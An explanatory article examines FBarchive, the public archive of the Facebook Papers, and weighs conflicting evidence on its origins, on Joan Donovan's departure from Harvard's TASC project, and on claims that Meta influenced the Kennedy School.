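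New America offered three explanations for the failures. Staff complained that Facebook rewarded people more for fixing crises than for preventing them, that short-term business goals won out, and that managers favoured problems they could measure. These explanations are plausible, but they come largely from employees frustrated enough to write about these problems, and the collection already over-represents such employees. New America also concluded that many of the employees were well-intentioned and working on very hard problems.

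Mirza used the archive for a more detailed study. The paper covers 19 internal studies of teenagers' health, lists 70 recommendations from them, and follows one proposal, Project Daisy, from testing to launch. Project Daisy hid the number of likes on other people's posts so that teenagers would feel less judged.

In the Instagram test, revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Some users said the feature benefited them and others, but also made popular posts harder to spot. In March 2020, Facebook's researchers tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram, calling the decision "a judgment call" and citing the positive response from policymakers, the press and academics. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes. Instagram introduced the feature 14 months later, in May 2021, and left it off by default.

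Mirza concludes that commercial interests took priority over teenagers' well-being. The delay fits that conclusion, since a later internal document discusses blocking the launch for missing commercial targets, including revenue. But the financial evidence is weaker than it looks. The documents do not state the confidence level for the margins of error, so Mirza assumed the usual 95%, which puts the loss on Instagram between 0.1% and 1.9%. The estimated loss on Facebook was 0.23%, give or take 2.29 points, which is too imprecise to rule out either a larger loss than Instagram's or a gain.

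This partly answers the scholars who asked in 2021 whether the papers contained real research or only summaries. At least some files include test results with margins of error, which outsiders can examine. But they do not include the underlying data, so nobody outside Meta can rerun the analysis. Mirza wrote that a team at Oxford University was also reviewing the papers for evidence about teenagers' well-being.

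There is little sign of wider use since then. New America and the Shorenstein Center both took part in the project. Mirza worked at the Kennedy School and called the archive's creators "our team". No prominent court filing or news investigation from 2024 to 2026 appears to credit FBarchive, though people may have used it without saying so. Massachusetts drew on Haugen's documents in its November 2023 lawsuit against Meta, according to Whistleblower Aid, but the papers had been circulating for two years by then. Litigants can also demand internal files directly from Meta, so they may have little need for a redacted archive.

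After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* announced a website that gives researchers on teenagers and social media another starting point. It catalogues 31 internal Meta studies, some from whistleblowers and others from litigation. After Babel, a newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, argues that social media harm adolescents, so the catalogue supports a particular argument, which FBarchive tries to avoid doing. The catalogue is far smaller than FBarchive but includes court material that Haugen never had.

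It is also unclear whether FBarchive still accepts new users. GIJN's guide, including its sign-up instructions, was still online in 2026, but there is no recent public account of anyone registering and opening a document.

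## Who started FBarchive, and did Meta influence it?

Joan Donovan proposed a searchable archive of the Facebook Papers in October 2021, and Latanya Sweeney's lab built it. Emails between Donovan and Sweeney support this account, although each side has since described its own part more broadly. Whether Meta influenced the project is less clear. The people building FBarchive worried about how the company would react, which affected some of their choices, but no public evidence shows that Meta controlled what went into the archive.

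Most of the emails are public because of Donovan. On November 28, 2023, nearly six weeks after the archive opened, Whistleblower Aid sent a disclosure on her behalf to Harvard's president, its general counsel and the US Secretary of Education, accusing the Kennedy School of taking Meta's side against her to protect donors. The lawyers were arguing her case, and they state that any factual claim without a citation comes from her. The emails they quote are therefore better evidence than their account of events, though they also chose which emails to quote.

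### The idea and the files

On October 16, 2021, Donovan emailed Sweeney with the subject line "Fb whistleblower docs?". She wrote that someone, whose name the lawyers have removed, had the whistleblower's files. The files were tens of thousands of photos of computer screens, taken with a phone. She asked whether Sweeney would talk with them both about "possibly making a searchable archive of these documents for the public interest", and perhaps host it.

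This is good evidence that Donovan made the proposal, but weaker evidence for her claim that she was the one who obtained the documents, because the email describes them as held by someone else. She may have received her own copy soon afterwards. By her account, she told a Kennedy School audience on October 29 that she had access to the documents.

The Lab gave a different account on FBarchive's history page, which Whistleblower Aid quotes. According to that page, the Lab received the files in "an anonymous drop", Donovan "immediately recognized" their value for research on misinformation, and Sweeney and the Lab began designing the platform. GIJN dates the drop to November 2021, after Donovan's email. Her lawyers call the Lab's version "patently false".

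The two versions are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Donovan had already proposed the archive by November, and the Lab could have received its copy then, from the person she had mentioned or from someone else. The word "Anonymous" may be meant to protect a source, much as the lawyers did when they removed that person's name. But the history page is misleading about the order of events, because it puts the arrival of the files before Donovan's interest and leaves out her proposal.

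In private, Sweeney gave Donovan more credit. In March 2023 she told Donovan that "you were part of the original concept", and in a June 2 email she wrote that "the concept starts with Frances and you" and called the Lab "the overwhelming contributor" to the project. Donovan had objected that a draft of the history was wrong about the drop, and Sweeney asked her what it should say instead. The disclosure quotes no reply, and the account of the anonymous drop was still on the page in late November.

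After the disclosure became public, Sweeney told The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, that she had been in charge of FBarchive from the start. Donovan's lawyers say Donovan "was leading the effort". Sweeney's claim is well supported for the work of building the archive. Donovan's first email had asked her to host it, and in June 2023 Donovan thanked her for carrying it forward. But Donovan also described the project as a three-way partnership between TASC, the Lab and the Shorenstein Center, and Sweeney's own emails show that the website listed three groups in November 2021, including TASC. Harvard Kennedy School credited the archive only to "a Kennedy School faculty member", which leaves Donovan out.

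### How TASC's name came off the site

In February 2023 Nancy Gibbs, director of the Shorenstein Center, announced that the Lab would continue the archive after TASC closed. Donovan replied that nobody had discussed this with her and that she was a partner in the project. On June 1 she complained to Sweeney that TASC's name and logo no longer appeared on the front page and that she could not sign in anymore.

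Sweeney answered that the front page listed only the organisations working on the archive at the time, while the history page would record everyone who had contributed. She said she ran all her projects this way and that the change had nothing to do with Donovan's troubles at the school. She blamed herself for the misunderstanding.

Her explanation is plausible, since she had promised Donovan a history page in March. But TASC still existed in June, and Donovan still worked at the school. If TASC was no longer an active contributor, that was at least partly because the dean had barred it from raising money or expanding its staff.

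### The Dean's Council meeting

Donovan traces her difficulties to October 29, 2021, when she spoke to the Dean's Council, which gives the Kennedy School money and advice. Gibbs interviewed her, partly about the Facebook Papers, and Donovan called them the "most important documents in internet history". Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and public policy until 2018, was in the audience. (Columbia Journalism Review's *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023) wrongly describes him as still holding the job.) According to Donovan, Schrage "monopolized the discussion", accused her of misreading the documents and kept speaking angrily until another council member raised her voice to calm him.

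A video recording contradicts much of this. The Kennedy School gave it to Stephanie Lee, who described it in *The Distortions of Joan Donovan*, a 2024 investigation for the Chronicle of Higher Education. HotAir's *Leading misinformation expert accused of misinformation* (2024), a post on a conservative blog, reprints the passage. Schrage began by saying that he disagreed with much of what he had heard, "but that's not the topic here". He did not mention the leaked files. He asked how Donovan defined misinformation and whether television news networks should be punished for reporting it. He also asked whether a company like Facebook should have to take down a news outlet that the Philippine government accused of spreading falsehoods. He spoke for three minutes. Donovan answered for five and a half without interruption, and he did not speak again.

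Donovan's attorney suggested that someone might have edited the video, but HotAir notes that there is no evidence of this.

The recording seriously undermines her description of the scene, but she does not seem to have invented her impression of it later. On November 8, 2021, long before she filed any complaint, she wrote to colleagues that Schrage had been "very angry with me". Semafor also reported in early 2023 that Schrage had aggressively challenged the premise of her work, but he disputed that account in an email to The Logic, the Canadian news site that published *I became a target*. The video cannot show what Schrage told the dean afterwards, if anything.

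### The dean's questions

Ten days after the meeting, the dean, Douglas Elmendorf, emailed Donovan and Gibbs with questions that he said arose from it. He asked how Donovan defined and measured misinformation, how it differed from misinformation in earlier eras, and how anyone could identify it without an "independent arbiter of truth". He also asked how her research supported her comments on current events because, he wrote, someone had pointed out to him that the school's journal on misinformation had published very little about Facebook.

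Donovan concluded that Facebook was speaking to the dean, directly or through intermediaries. Its public relations staff had said so often that the company should not be an "arbiter of truth" that the phrase had become a joke among researchers. The recording slightly supports her conclusion, because Elmendorf's questions about how to define misinformation and who judges the truth resemble the ones Schrage had asked. But Schrage had asked them in front of the whole council, so the dean could have picked them up without hearing from Facebook privately. They are also ordinary questions to ask someone who studies misinformation. The remark about the journal did come from someone, but Elmendorf did not say who.

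They discussed the questions at a meeting in January 2022, where Donovan felt he was trying to "poke holes in the work". The only result she reports is that Sweeney passed on a request to expand the methods section of a TASC website. Donovan did so and heard no more about it.

### The pledge and the end of TASC

On December 7, 2021, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for a centre on artificial intelligence. On August 24, 2022, Elmendorf told Donovan that TASC would have to wind down by June 2024. Until then she could not raise money, start projects or hire anyone except to replace people who left. By her account, he said she had become "too prominent" and, as a member of staff, did not have academic freedom. In July 2023 the school brought the closing date forward to August 31, and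 Donovan moved to Boston University.

Her lawyers describe the pledge as a carrot and Schrage's behaviour as a stick, but the timing does little to support this. Donovan herself wrote that the gift "must have been months in the works", so a meeting in late October is unlikely to have prompted it. The Harvard Crimson reported that none of the money went to the Kennedy School. Elmendorf told the Chronicle that the gift "played no role whatsoever", and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also denied any involvement. A gift of that size could make any Harvard dean more careful, even one whose school received nothing, but the disclosure quotes no message connecting the gift to Donovan.

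The disclosure also cites Elmendorf's friendship with Sheryl Sandberg, who was Facebook's chief operating officer in 2021 and had been his undergraduate advisee. The friendship gave him reason to be careful about decisions on Facebook research, and perhaps to leave them to someone else, but it does not show that she asked him for anything. Donovan also claims that a senior Facebook executive sat in on her course in 2020 to monitor it. The school had allowed the executive to attend, but the motive is Donovan's inference.

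Harvard Kennedy School said that faculty members must lead its research projects, and that Donovan was staff. It said that TASC's original faculty leader had left and nobody suitable had the time and interest to take over, so it gave the project more than a year to close. The project closed a year and a week after the August meeting. The school also says that it did not fire her and that most of her team stayed in new roles. Elmendorf told The Harvard Crimson that faculty members employ roughly 200 research staff and have the final say over projects, fundraising and publication.

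Donovan replied that nobody had told her of the rule when she joined and that Harvard routinely made exceptions, including for her. She has a point, because the school had let her run TASC for years and Sweeney, a professor there, was its co-principal investigator. Donovan also says that she had found a tenured anthropologist to lead TASC at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard centre for internet research. The plan fell through in February 2023. According to Donovan, the centre's executive director told her that she lacked the "political capital" to take on someone the dean had "targeted".

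The faculty rule is probably only part of the explanation, and Donovan's prominence is a better-supported additional reason than pressure from Meta. According to Columbia Journalism Review, unnamed sources told the student newspaper in February 2023 that she was drawing too much attention. That same month, *Inside Harvard’s misinformation meltdown* (Smith and Matsakis, 2023) used interviews and internal documents to describe Harvard's discomfort with her "high-profile and politically charged work". Eleven former members of TASC later told the Chronicle that they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta, though most of them would not have known what the dean discussed with donors.

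Donovan told Columbia Journalism Review that the result was the same whether Meta had pressed Elmendorf or he had realised on his own that her work would upset donors. That is true for her and for TASC, but the distinction matters a great deal in judging Meta, because in the second case the company need not have done anything.

When Lee confronted her with the contradictions, Donovan stood by the disclosure. "I didn't make up anything," she said, adding that it would be easy to disprove if she had. The recording contradicted her account of the meeting, but a claim about private pressure on a dean is much harder to disprove.

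### How the team prepared for Facebook's reaction

The emails about FBarchive itself are more useful than the timing of gifts and meetings, because they show what its builders were worried about.

When Donovan told colleagues about the dean's questions on November 8, 2021, she warned that this would "bring the heat". Sweeney suggested taking TASC's name, or the names of all three groups, off the website that day. She saw no reason to "put a target on the project" and let Facebook claim bias before the work had begun. Whistleblower Aid says the aim was to avoid agitating the dean, but in the passage it quotes, Sweeney mentions only Facebook and its "discrediting campaign". Donovan wanted to keep her name on the project. She later found a saved copy of the site from March 5, 2023 that still listed TASC, so the suggestion seems to have had little lasting effect.

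In April 2022 Sweeney drafted a note to Elmendorf and sent it to Donovan and Laura Manley, the Shorenstein Center's executive director, for comment. Sweeney argued that FBarchive could help Facebook by getting "a thousand great minds" working on content moderation and other problems the company had not solved. She wrote that Elmendorf might share this idea with Schrage or Sandberg and suggest that Facebook's researchers work with the team after the launch. Donovan does not know whether Sweeney ever sent the note to Elmendorf. In the draft, Sweeney tries to win the company over but does not offer to remove or soften anything in the archive.

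The team returned to the subject on August 25, 2022, the day after Elmendorf told Donovan that TASC would close. She missed the meeting but received the notes. According to the disclosure, the group discussed whether and how to give Facebook an overview of the archive, and someone worried that Schrage would leave the dean with his "feathers ruffled". Donovan's lawyers concede that it might be reasonable for a university to manage Facebook's expectations, but they object that the team was also managing the dean's. That seems a fair reading of the remark, which suggests that some of the staff expected Schrage to have influence with the dean.

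Worry about Facebook's reaction was one reason for keeping commentary off the archive's site. Donovan had wanted the launch to include efforts to explain the documents to the public, and in June 2023 she called the quieter approach "a waste of public impact". But this influence was far from control, and none of the emails quoted in the disclosure contains a request from Meta, or from Elmendorf, to withhold a document.

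### Meta's review before the launch

Sweeney told The Harvard Crimson that a few weeks before the public launch, the team invited Meta to check the archive for security and privacy problems and suggest redactions, "which we independently elected to accept or reject". Bajak reported that the team turned down most of Meta's requests, which supports her account.

Sweeney also said that Meta "exerted no influence over FBarchive". That depends on what counts as influence, since the review let the company propose changes, but by her account the team made every decision. Asking Meta was sensible because it knows who its junior employees are and could spot names that the Lab had missed. Meta also already had the originals, so the review revealed little to the company. A breakdown of the requests by type would let outsiders check that the team refused those that would only have spared Meta embarrassment.

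The archive's existence also counts against the disclosure's claim that Meta had "succeeded in co-opting Harvard University". The Kennedy School closed TASC but let the Lab finish FBarchive and open it to the public. Donovan responds that the result is less ambitious and less open than the archive she had planned. That may well be true, since she wanted workshops and public explanation to go with it.

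### What came of the complaint

Donovan asked for an investigation of Harvard and for its results to be made public. The Massachusetts attorney general's office said it had received the complaint and was reviewing it, according to Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder*. The US Department of Education would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Donovan told Columbia Journalism Review in December 2023 that she was also filing a wrongful-termination action against Harvard. As of 2026, neither agency appears to have announced findings, and there is no public sign of a ruling or settlement in her case.
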